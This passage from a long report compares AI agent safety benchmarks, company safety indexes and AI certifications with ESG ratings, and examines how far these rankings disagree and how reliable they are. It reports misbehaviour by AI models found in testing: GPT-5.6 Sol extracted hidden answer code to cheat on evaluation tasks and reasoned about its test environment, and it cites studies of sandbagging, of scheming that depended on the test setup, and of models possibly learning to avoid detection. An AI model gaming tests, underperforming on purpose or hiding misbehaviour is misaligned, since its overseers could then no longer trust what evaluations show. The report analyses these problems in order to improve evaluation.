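Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench and the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 was the safest on ODCV-Bench and tied for least safe on AgentDojo.

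Li and colleagues summarised the agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings match and averages about 0.25 for four unrelated rankings. They found a W of 0.10, which is no better than chance. Ignoring ties, this corresponds to an average correlation between rankings of about −0.2, compared with 0.54 for the six ESG raters.

Comparing these tests with ESG ratings is a little unfair, because ESG raters all claim to rate ESG, whereas obeying a criminal and falling for a trick are different failings. A good part of the disagreement between the AI tests therefore comes from differences in scope. The samples were also small. AgentHarm had 50 tasks per model, so GPT-5.4's score of 4% could plausibly reflect a true rate anywhere from 1% to 13%. Ten of the twelve models scored zero on InjecAgent, so it gives almost no information about their order.

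The disagreement between the two injection tests is harder to explain away. Three of the most capable models fell for every attack in AgentDojo and for none in InjecAgent. Li and colleagues argue that the AgentDojo result is a real weakness, because models scored similarly across its simulated workplaces. This shows that AgentDojo is internally consistent, but it doesn't explain why the same models resisted every attack in InjecAgent, which tests the same weakness. A rater with a single "resists manipulation" category would get opposite answers from the two tests.

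*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 older models on AgentHarm, InjecAgent and R-Judge, which asks a model to judge whether records of other agents' behaviour are unsafe. The median correlation between benchmarks was only 0.22. Wang and colleagues stress that this disagreement doesn't make any of the tests invalid, but a developer who switched from one benchmark's score to another's could choose a different model.

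Their work also shows how misleading a small sample can be. With seven models, the rankings on AgentHarm and on one R-Judge measure had a correlation of −0.64, which would suggest that models that are careful in one respect tend to be careless in the other. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Early studies of agents' public-interest conduct will probably cover few models, so their correlations could mislead in the same way.

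A fairer comparison with ESG ratings is between tests that are supposed to measure the same thing. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by concept, and set aside eight that couldn't rank the models reliably. The reasoning tests ranked models similarly. Tests of refusal, bias and the ability to detect unsafe content often correlated weakly with other tests of the same concept, and sometimes the correlations were near or below zero.

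"Bias" may be several things, and without a precise account of what each safety test is meant to capture, Desai and colleagues can't tell whether the tests measure bias badly or are based on different concepts of it. They therefore do not conclude that the tests are badly made. ESG researchers have the same difficulty with human rights and taxes.

Some kinds of test may agree more than others. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the rankings of 26 small models varied substantially across three safety suites but were more stable in two others, partly because those two used shorter, simpler prompts. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks and 192 models, and found that three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm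 that depends on context. This suggests that safety scores reflect some consistent differences between models, but that a single score would mix at least three qualities.

### Scores that reward caution or skill

An agent can raise some safety scores by doing less, much as a company can raise its ESG score by publishing more policies. For example, a purchasing agent that never places an order would have no record of misconduct toward suppliers. *RSI Arena* (2026) compares ten models that AI agents had trained, on tasks that didn't mention safety. The model with the lowest risk score refused 22.8% of harmless requests, compared with 2.4% for a standard model from NVIDIA.

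Desai and colleagues found that models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a forum post about the 192-model study, points out that combining the two in one total can therefore cancel out much of what each would show separately. A strict model and a permissive one could get the same total, and a change in the weights could put either one ahead. Weights should matter more than they do in ESG ratings when models that score well in one category tend to score badly in another.

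An agent's skill can distort its score in either direction. AgentHarm gives higher scores to agents that complete less of a harmful task, so an agent that tries and fails scores as well as one that refuses. Among the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared, Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score, though it is a small model with one of the lowest scores on a test of scientific knowledge. It may have refused often, or it may have been too weak to complete the harmful tasks.

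Other tests favour more capable models. Ren and colleagues (2024) found in *Safetywashing* that scores on many safety benchmarks rose with general capability. A developer could so present an ordinary improvement in skill as progress on safety, much as a fund manager might present ordinary stock-picking as ethical investing.

Developers often report BBQ as their only test of bias, but Desai and colleagues found that model rankings on its accuracy score matched rankings on reasoning tests more closely than they matched rankings on other bias tests. For example, one BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

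### Disagreement among judges

Rules can determine whether an agent made a payment on time, but deciding whether it misled someone usually takes a judge, and many testers now use a language model for that. Desai and colleagues examined whether two benchmarks rank models alike because they test the same concept or because they use the same scoring format. Both predicted similar rankings, but format was about twice as strong a predictor. When the researchers classified benchmarks only by whether they used an AI judge, shared use of an AI judge predicted similar rankings, but testing the same concept no longer did.

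Two tests may agree because their judges share the same biases, in which case averaging the scores wouldn't remove them. If an AI judge scored an agent on honesty, fairness and harm, one overall impression might also affect all three scores, as in the rater effect in ESG ratings. Nobody seems to have measured this for agents' public-interest conduct.

AI judges also disagree with one another. *Limited Marginal Benefit of Reasoning-Heavy LLM Deployment in ESG Narrative Scoring* (2026) compared the scores, from 1 to 5, that four language models from different providers gave to Japanese companies' ESG reporting. The paper measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The models agreed fairly well, at 0.65, on how far a company followed external standards, which is often clear from whether the report mentions them. Agreement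 was only 0.36 on how specific the company's targets were and 0.30 on whether it tracked its progress properly.

The four models ranked the companies similarly, with a rank correlation of about 0.7, roughly the level of the ESG raters who agree best. They often differed by a point in the scores they gave each company. This hardly matters for a ranking, but if a badge requires a 4, the choice of judge could decide who gets it.

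The same pattern would probably appear in negotiation transcripts. If a tester knows that no rival offer exists, any competent judge can spot a message that quotes one. Judging whether "we are looking at other options" misled the sawmill is much harder.

Testers can reduce the influence of any single judge by using several. ODCV-Bench uses a panel of four AI judges and leaves out a judge's score when the judge and the model under test belong to the same family. The panel's Krippendorff's alpha was 0.81, compared with 0.55 for the ESG raters. But the four judges scored the same transcripts with the same instructions, so the alpha measures agreement only on scoring, the last step. In the AgentHarm runs by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.4 was the only judge and also one of the models under test, and it tied for the best score. Li and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5.4 may have favoured itself.

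Researchers usually check AI judges against human labels. On R-Judge's labelled records, GPT-4o agreed with the labels 74.4% of the time, and most other models did little better than chance. There seems to be little published evidence on how often people agree with each other about an agent's treatment of outsiders. Without that evidence, a mismatch between an AI judge and a human label could mean either that the judge is poor or that the case is debatable.

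Judges may also bring their own priorities. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) reports how models answered a survey question, earlier put to human investors, about how much various issues matter to a company's long-term value on a scale from 0 to 4. On the treatment of suppliers, the models' average of 2.36 was close to the investors' 2.31, but GPT-5 gave 1.95 and GPT-4.1 gave 1.29. On greenhouse gas emissions, the models averaged 3.41 and the investors 2.50. The question was about financial value, so these scores aren't moral weights, but they do show that a tester who lets a language model decide how much the sawmill counts would get a different answer from each model.

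### How one scoring rule can move a result

A tester also has to decide what counts as success, and sometimes a degenerate strategy exploits that choice. R-Judge's main score, F1, combines how many unsafe records a model catches with how often its "unsafe" verdicts are right. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time scores:

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a model that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.690. Wang and colleagues found that five of 21 models scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. A measure that averages accuracy on safe and on unsafe records gives a model that labels everything unsafe 0.5, the same as guessing.

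A recent example comes from a test of capability, not conduct. In June, METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, used software tasks to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

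| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, though both come from the same set of attempts. METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, puts the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. One problem is that only five of the suite's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

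Each scoring rule is reasonable for a different purpose. Someone who wants to know how much honest work the model can do should count cheating as failure, while someone worried about what it could achieve if it ignored the rules might count it as success. The same issue could arise in a test of the purchasing agent. If the agent found the sawmill's lowest acceptable price in a file it wasn't meant to open and then negotiated politely, one rater might score the polite negotiation, another might discard the run, and a third might treat opening the file as the most important part of the run.

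### When a model detects a test

Some companies improve their paperwork for a rater, and AI models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues list this among the reasons safety scores are hard to trust, because a model may "sandbag", or deliberately underperform. Tests of conduct raise the opposite concern, that a model might treat suppliers more fairly in a simulation than in a real market.

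METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. Testers therefore can't assume that a model treats a simulation as real. The finding doesn't prove that the test made GPT-5.6 Sol behave better, and the model cheated a good deal in plain view.

Small changes to a test can alter an agent's conduct for other reasons. Li and colleagues describe a study of scheming, or pursuing hidden goals by deception. Removing one tool from the agent's environment cut the rate of scheming from 59% to 3%, and adding oversight sometimes raised it by up to 25%. A rater who saw only one version of that environment would not know how easily the score could change.

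A fall in detected misbehaviour doesn't always mean that models have improved. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported the model's misbehaviour, because this suggested that more serious problems would show up too. METR says it could become more concerned if future models misbehave much less in tests, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It adds that outsiders can't determine whether this has happened with an ordinary test before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

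## Existing audits, indexes and labels for AI

A firm choosing an AI agent will seldom see results like those from the agent benchmarks. It is more likely to see a published grade for the company that built the underlying model, or a certificate on the vendor's website. Most of these schemes rate companies rather than agents, so the furniture maker would have to guess how its purchasing agent treats a sawmill.

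### Three ratings of AI companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, especially from AI, grades companies from A to F in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparing for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing. Most of the evidence came from published documents, many of them the companies' own, and five companies also answered a survey. Seven outside experts graded the domains they knew best. The Institute averaged their grades within each domain and then averaged the six domains.

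Anthropic came first in the 2026 AI Safety Index with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4. OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores don't certify how safely a company's models perform in use.

The Institute let each reviewer decide how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. It keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a C means that the reviewers agreed or that some gave a B and others a D.

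*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies only on whether they disclose 100 pieces of information about their main model and how people use it. IBM scored 95, the average was 41, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. A company earns the point for carbon emissions by publishing the figure, regardless of how high the emissions are.

Two members of the research team separately scored each company on each indicator and agreed in 89.4% of cases. The companies' initial scores averaged about 31 out of 100, and two scorers awarding points at random at that rate would agree about 57% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore roughly 0.75, well above the 0.30 to 0.36 that AI judges reached on companies' ESG targets and progress. But checking whether a company has published a number is easier than judging those.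 Both scorers also followed the same rules, and a different team might have chosen another hundred indicators.

Seven companies wrote their own reports for the Transparency Index. For the other six, the researchers searched public documents with the help of an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4. On average, the agent found relevant information that people had missed on 13 indicators per company and missed information that people had found on eight. The researchers still had to check its findings, because some only looked relevant. One of the six companies was Anthropic, so the agent was searching for evidence about its own developer.

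SaferAI, another non-profit organisation, rates only what companies promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks, their policies for managing catastrophic risks from advanced AI, on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, and the median company 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 51%.

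SaferAI published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores, so a company that considers its scores unfair can dispute a particular sentence. ESG raters usually reveal much less. But the scores rate frameworks, which are plans that a company may not follow. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which had committed to sharing evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document where developers normally report them.

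### How far the indexes agree

Eight companies appear in both the July 2026 Safety Index and the December 2025 Transparency Index, and SaferAI scored five of them.

| Company | Safety Index, July 2026 | Transparency Index, rank among 13 | SaferAI, safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 4 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 7 | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 5 | 20% |
| Meta | 1.32 | 9 | 21% |
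| Alibaba | 0.87 | 10 | no framework |
| xAI | 0.65 | 12 (tied) | 16% |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 8 | no framework |
| Mistral | 0.33 | 11 | no framework |

The two rankings of the eight companies have a correlation of 0.79. Two random orderings would match this closely less than one time in forty. Correlations between pairs of ESG raters averaged 0.54, and the highest was 0.71.

Most of the agreement comes from the gap between the leaders and the rest. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are the top three of the eight companies in both indexes. Among the other five, the correlation is only 0.2, so the indexes are little help to someone choosing between companies such as Alibaba and Mistral.

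DeepSeek's rank changes the most, from fourth of the eight companies on transparency to seventh on safety, which is an example of scope divergence. Wan and colleagues credited it with disclosing more about its computing resources than all but two companies. It has no published safety framework, and the Safety Index reviewers failed it in that domain. Two Stanford summaries, CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) and HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), put DeepSeek only one point ahead of Meta on transparency, 32 to 31.

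The indexes came out seven months apart. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) appeared in the same month as the Transparency Index, and the correlation between the two across the seven companies they both cover is 0.71.

SaferAI's scores rank the five companies it shares with the July Safety Index in the same order, except that Google and Meta are swapped. For the six companies that SaferAI shares with the Transparency Index, including Amazon, the correlation is 0.54. This equals the average correlation between ESG ratings, but six companies in random order would match at least as well about 15% of the time. Stelling and colleagues attribute their differences from other ratings to their focus on explicit commitments. Google's framework relied on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", while Meta's set out concrete threat scenarios.

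The Safety Index is not independent of SaferAI's ratings, because the Institute uses SaferAI's indicators in its safety frameworks domain and SaferAI supplied evidence for it. This overlap may partly explain their similar rankings, as overlap probably did for KLD and MSCI. SaferAI nevertheless graded more harshly, giving Anthropic 34% for its framework where the Institute's reviewers gave it a B-. Anthropic had replaced the framework between the two assessments, but SaferAI was also measuring against an ideal that it considers aspirational.

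### When a score changes

The average score in the Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but Wan and colleagues had also changed the test. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were reworked and nine stayed the same, and some were deliberately made stricter. The lower average therefore reflects both changes in companies' behaviour and changes in the test, as did the fall in Refinitiv's ESG scores in 2020. The title of Stanford HAI's article nevertheless calls the drop in the index a decline in transparency.

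Some companies disclosed less in 2025 than in 2024. AI21 Labs published its energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta, whose score fell from 60 to 31, released no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Mistral's score fell from 55 to 18, probably partly because it stopped writing its own report for the index. Only 30% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

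Companies can also raise their scores by responding to the first results. After Wan and colleagues sent these out, companies corrected or added to their disclosures, and scores rose by 9.7 points on average. In an ESG rating, this would be a worrying sign that paperwork counts for more than conduct. It is less of a problem in an index of disclosure, because a company that publishes more has become more transparent. But reading IBM's score of 95 as a measure of responsible behaviour would be a mistake.

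In the Safety Index, Meta rose from sixth to fourth between December and July, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Only 0.19 points separated fourth place from eighth in December, so small changes were enough to reorder the companies. xAI's score, however, fell from 1.17 to 0.65. For the first time, it had not answered the Institute's survey, and participation is one of the 37 indicators. S&P Global's questionnaire creates a similar problem for ESG ratings.

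The same reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if a model approached a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has started to erode before governments have a lasting replacement for it.

AI companies can rewrite their frameworks, much as a fund manager can rewrite a prospectus. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which the final version left out. Grok 4, released a month before the final version, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking ability. A rater who checked the company only against its current promises would have found nothing wrong. Repeated editions of an index help raters catch such changes, as long as they keep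 the old documents.

### Certificates and a tool for investors

The best-known certificate for AI is based on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. *Integrating ESG and AI* describes it as guidance for leaders and boards on running an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and checks that control an organisation's use of AI. To be certified, an organisation pays a certification body to examine its documents and interview its staff.

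The certificate covers the management system, and the organisation chooses which parts of its business to include. The standard requires the organisation to assess how its AI systems could affect individuals and society, but lets it set its own objectives. A vendor could therefore assess the effect of hard bargaining on sawmills, decide it is acceptable, and still pass. The certificate contains only process claims, which the vendor can truthfully advertise if it says what was certified.

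AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents launched in 2025 by the American start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, comes closer to assessing the agent itself. Vendors pay for certification, which combines a review of their safeguards with technical tests of the agent, for example for data leaks and invented answers. The standard's section on society covers misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or weapons, but not an agent lying about a rival offer during a negotiation.

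The start-up also arranges insurance for agents. If certified agents cause as many claims as uncertified ones, the insurers lose money and have a reason to demand a better test, a check that ESG raters lack. Claims records could partly do for agent ratings what default records do for credit ratings, but they would cover only harm that leads to a claim. A sawmill that accepted a low price because of an agent's bluff, for example, will probably never know it had a claim.

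The framework in *Integrating ESG and AI* is the closest thing investors have to an ESG rating of AI, though it is now mainly of historical interest. Researchers from Data61, part of Australia's national science agency, and the investment manager Alphinity released it in April 2024. An investor using it looks at how a company uses AI, checks ten indicators of how the company governs that use, and can then examine particular risks in depth. The evidence comes largely from conversations with the company and from its disclosures.

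The developers based the framework on interviews with 28 companies. About a third of the companies they invited declined, some because they had done little with AI and some because the subject was commercially sensitive. To protect privacy, the interviewers took notes but didn't record the interviews. That probably made companies more candid, but outsiders can't check what they said. The framework doesn't require anyone to test an AI system.

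### Audit laws and voluntary promises

Governments have started to turn companies' own frameworks into legal duties. California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can show compliance with the European Union's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which obliges them to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. Neither law leaves everything to the company. The European code, for example, sets criteria for what a framework should contain.

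Like the greenwashing cases, SB 53 holds a company to its own promises. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Under most of the frameworks, the company "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or will take them "as appropriate", and it is unclear who makes the final decision. With such loose wording, even an auditor with access to every internal email might find no breach.

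Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. In September 2026, California's governor reportedly signed SB 813, on independent organisations that verify AI, and AB 1405, on AI auditors.

The value of such audits depends partly on whether the legal text requires the auditor to verify that a framework exists, that the company followed it, or that the measures in it work. Finding that the company followed the framework supports a claim about process, but a claim that the measures work is about outcomes and needs tests like those in the agent studies, whose results disagree.

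Auditors also need to be independent, because a company that chooses and pays its auditor can shop for a lenient one, as borrowers can with credit ratings. In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute added questions about companies' financial, governance and commercial ties to their outside evaluators. Wan and colleagues found that only five of the 13 companies even named the outside parties they had contracted to evaluate risks.

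The third question is whether a company that passes gains protection in court. An early draft of SB 813 offered developers certified by a private body some protection in lawsuits over injuries. Supporters could argue that this would persuade developers to accept checks they could otherwise avoid. It would also make a lenient certifier far more valuable. An inflated ESG rating may bring a company cheaper loans, but an inflated certificate with legal protection could leave an injured person without compensation. Anyone relying on a certificate under the law would therefore need to know whether the final text kept this protection.

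Other arrangements are voluntary. The White House accord of September 2026 provides for an external auditor, but no one can force companies to follow it. Some laboratories have also promised to let outside evaluators work on their premises. This could address METR's point that outsiders need deep access to tell whether a model has learned to hide misbehaviour, because these evaluators can see unpublished training records. But they depend on the company for that access, and a company that dislikes their findings may be able to end it.

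A voluntary promise can have legal consequences if a company advertises that it keeps the promise. General rules against misleading statements would then apply, as they did to fund managers who had no duty to write an ESG policy.

### Penalties for false claims about AI

American authorities already use those rules against "AI washing", which means exaggerating what an AI product does or falsely claiming to use AI. In March 2024 the SEC announced settlements with two investment advisers. Delphia, which paid $225,000, had claimed to use its clients' data in an AI system that chose investments, but the SEC found that it had no such system. Global Predictions, which paid $175,000, had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. Neither firm admitted or denied the findings.

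In January 2025 the SEC brought a case against Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking restaurant orders. Presto had claimed the product removed the need for staff to take orders, but most orders still needed human help. The SEC imposed no fine, partly because of the company's poor finances.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has acted against companies over claims about how well their AI products work. DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", agreed in 2024 to pay $193,000. The FTC alleged that it had never tested whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer. In a 2025 case, Workado had advertised a tool as 98% accurate at detecting text written by AI, but according to the FTC, independent tests found 53% accuracy on general text, barely better than chance. AccessiBe agreed to pay $1 million over claims that its AI tool could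 make any website meet accessibility standards for people with disabilities.

The case closest to a claim about the public interest involved IntelliVision, which advertised its facial recognition software as having zero gender or racial bias. The FTC alleged in December 2024 that the company had no evidence for this claim, and that it had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people, not the millions it had claimed. IntelliVision settled without a fine and may no longer make such claims without proper testing.

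All of these cases ended in settlements, so no court has ruled on the facts. Most resemble the greenwashing cases, because the authority compared a specific claim with something it could check, such as an accuracy test or the number of faces. The FTC didn't have to decide what a fair facial recognition system is, because a difference in error rates between groups is enough to refute a claim of "zero bias". It would have much less to test if a vendor said that its agent "treats suppliers responsibly".

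The penalties were also far smaller than the US$17.5 million that Invesco paid over its ESG claims. The firms were mostly small, so their penalties are weak evidence of how severely an authority would treat a large AI company.

In December 2025 the FTC set aside its own order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate detailed customer reviews unrelated to any real experience. The order addressed harm that customers might do to other people with the tool. The reversal is a discouraging precedent for anyone hoping that regulators will police agents' treatment of outsiders, though it is only one case.

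### Which ESG weaknesses recur

| Scheme | What it rates | Main evidence | Who pays or runs it | Policies or conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Company | Public documents, survey, benchmarks | Non-profit | Mostly policies, some conduct |
| Transparency Index | Company and its main model | Disclosures | University researchers | Disclosure |
| SaferAI's scores | Company's safety framework | The framework's text | Non-profit | Policies |
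| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisation's management system | Documents and interviews | Certified organisation pays | Procedures |
| AIUC-1 | AI agent and its safeguards | Documents and technical tests | Vendor pays | Both |
| ESG-AI framework | Company that uses AI | Company interviews and disclosures | Investors use it | Mostly policies |

The Safety Index most resembles ESG ratings in its attention to policies. Nine of its 37 indicators, about a quarter, cover current harms, compared with the 30% of ESG metrics that record outputs. Some of these nine measure safeguards rather than harms, such as whether the company watermarks its models' output. Together, the nine make up one-sixth of the final grade.

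Missing information causes the same problem. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't easily tell a company with poor practices from one that says little, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. A company with an excellent but secret security programme therefore gets a poor grade, while a company that invents a programme might get a better one. Stelling and colleagues accept the same risk, and argue that companies should publish these commitments anyway.

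The indexes seem to avoid one ESG problem because no company pays for its grade, but they have other ties to companies. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, and ranked it third of twelve. SaferAI disclosed its role, but European law would not let an ESG rater sell consulting from the legal entity that issues its ratings. Klyman, who helped lead the Transparency Index, took a job at Google in October 2025. According to the paper, the scores were final by then and a colleague reviewed his contributions.

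The Safety Index also rewards agreement with the Institute's own views. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the Institute, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. That is a legitimate position for a campaigning organisation, but a company could reject it and still be careful. The indicator is at least public, so readers who disagree with the statement can discount it.

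The scores may also reflect a halo effect. Anthropic ranked first in five of the six domains, perhaps because it does most things better than its competitors, or because reviewers who respect its research score its governance more generously. Berg and colleagues could test for this effect in ESG ratings because they had each rater's separate scores. The same test isn't possible here because the Institute keeps individual reviewers' scores confidential.

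### Whether any scheme measures public-interest conduct

The current harms domain of the Safety Index is the nearest attempt. Besides benchmark results, it covers serious incidents, companies' responses to them, and military use of their models. These indicators concern people who never chose to use the product. The reviewers criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements" but still gave it a B-, the best grade in the domain. Because the domain gives one grade for nine indicators, good benchmark results can offset a troubling contract, and readers can't see how much each indicator counted. The Institute calls benchmark performance a floor and says that the domain probably understates real harm.

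Benchmarks also test a model, but the furniture maker uses an agent with its own instructions, tools and counterparties. In the agent studies, changes to details like these were enough to turn a good result into a bad one. AIUC-1 tests agents, but for the risks that worry a vendor's customers and insurers.

Companies publish too little data for outsiders to fill the gap. Stanford HAI reports that the 13 companies share almost nothing about the environmental or social effects of their models. Wan and colleagues found no company that published detailed figures on how much its main model is used. Without usage figures, a researcher who learned that AI agents had cheated a hundred suppliers couldn't tell whether that was one negotiation in a thousand or one in a million.

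The furniture maker's agent could run on a model from the highest-graded company, carry an AIUC-1 certificate and come from a vendor certified under ISO/IEC 42001. Even if the grade and both certifications were deserved, the sawmill owner would still not know whether the cheaper offer the agent mentions is real.

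## What a defensible public-interest claim about an AI agent would look like

If the vendor of the furniture maker's agent wrote on its website, "This purchasing agent is socially responsible," nobody could prove the claim false, because it doesn't specify whom the agent is responsible to or for what. If a sawmill owner complained that the agent had bluffed, the vendor could answer that it avoids suppliers who pollute. A defensible claim has to be narrow enough that specific evidence could refute it.

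### Rewriting one claim

The table rewrites the vendor's claim in stages, with made-up figures.

| Kind of claim | Wording | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | This purchasing agent is socially responsible. | None |
| Process | We instruct version 4.2 never to invent rival offers, we store all its messages for two years, and our staff check 200 negotiations a month. | Missing messages, or a month without checks |
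| Outcome | In November 2026 an outside tester ran version 4.2, on a named language model and under orders to cut costs by a tenth, through 2,000 simulated negotiations with small European sawmills. It invented a rival offer in 14 of them (0.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4% to 1.2%). | A repeat of the test with a clearly higher rate, or invented offers that the tester missed |
| Comparison | From March to August 2026, one furniture maker assigned its timber orders at random to version 4.2 or to its own buyers. The agent's orders led to payment nine days sooner on average (95% confidence interval 6 to 12 days). | Payment records that show otherwise, or signs that the firm chose which orders the agent got |

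An auditor can check the process claim from the vendor's records, but the claim would still be true if the agent ignored its instructions and bluffed every day. *Delegation Rights* (2026), a paper on agents that act through their users' accounts, recommends certifying whether an agent stays within its authorised limits and leaves a record that others can review. It also proposes a separate certificate for each task, so permission to compare products would not include permission to pay for them. On that principle, a certificate for negotiating with sawmills would not cover the agent's choice of plating works.

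Testers can turn some duties into events to look for in a log. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) does this for five duties that agency law places on anyone who negotiates for someone else, including staying within one's authority, keeping the principal's secrets and making no false factual claims. However, its candour score counts only how often an agent misreports an offer to its own principal, so an agent could get a perfect candour score and still invent offers when writing to the other party.

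The outcome claim specifies a population, a test, a date and a version, so a critic knows what to repeat. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a framework by Salaudeen and colleagues that suggests three ways to challenge such a claim. The first is construct validity, which is whether a test measures the property it is supposed to measure. Here, the tester's judge may have missed invented offers phrased as hints. The second is content validity, which is whether the test covers every relevant part of that property. The claim meets this standard only because it is limited to invented offers. If the vendor shortened it to "honest in 99.3% of negotiations", a critic could ask whether the test covered false deadlines. The third is external validity, which is whether the result holds in other settings. The agent may bluff more often with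 real sawmills.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that regulators should permit reliance on an AI system only for uses that the evidence supports. For example, evidence that a system detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs supports using it only for that task. Similarly, testing an AI agent with European sawmills gives a buyer little evidence of how it treats a haulage firm in Vietnam.

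To claim that sawmills are better off because of the agent, the vendor needs a comparison with what would have happened without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises researchers not to write "AI causes improvement in X" unless they define the treatment, the quantity they estimated and the study period. The comparison claim in the table defines all three, but it applies to only one firm. A firm that told the agent to pay as late as possible would get a different result.

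Each claim should also disclose how much the tester took on trust. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance for audits of the most advanced AI developers. At the lowest, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and at the highest they can rule out significant deception. They think nobody can yet carry out an audit at either of the top two levels.

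### Where the comparison with companies fails

Someone testing an AI agent can run the same negotiation a hundred times, then change one instruction and run it a hundred times more, whereas an ESG rater can't rerun 2014 at Barrick Gold with a different pay policy. The tester can also log every message, and so doesn't have to estimate missing data the way ESG raters often do.

Repeating a test shows how much an agent's results vary by chance. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each task in two sets of tests, with the randomness setting at zero where the developer allowed it. They scored a model's consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A model that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores only 0.36. Consistency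 was low for all the models, and many also did worse when given reworded instructions with the same meaning. A rater who ran each negotiation once would therefore be reporting results that were partly due to chance. More runs reduce that error but don't correct for badly chosen scenarios.

Agents also change much faster than companies. A vendor can replace the underlying model overnight, and the furniture maker can change the agent's conduct by adding one line to its instructions. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They suggest that each certificate list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and lapse or drop to a lower level when these change materially. There is no agreement yet on what counts as material. If every change counts, the vendor will be retesting constantly, but if only a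 few do, the certificate will soon be out of date.

A single model update could also put several vendors' test results out of date on the same day. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used agents and reports that nearly all run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

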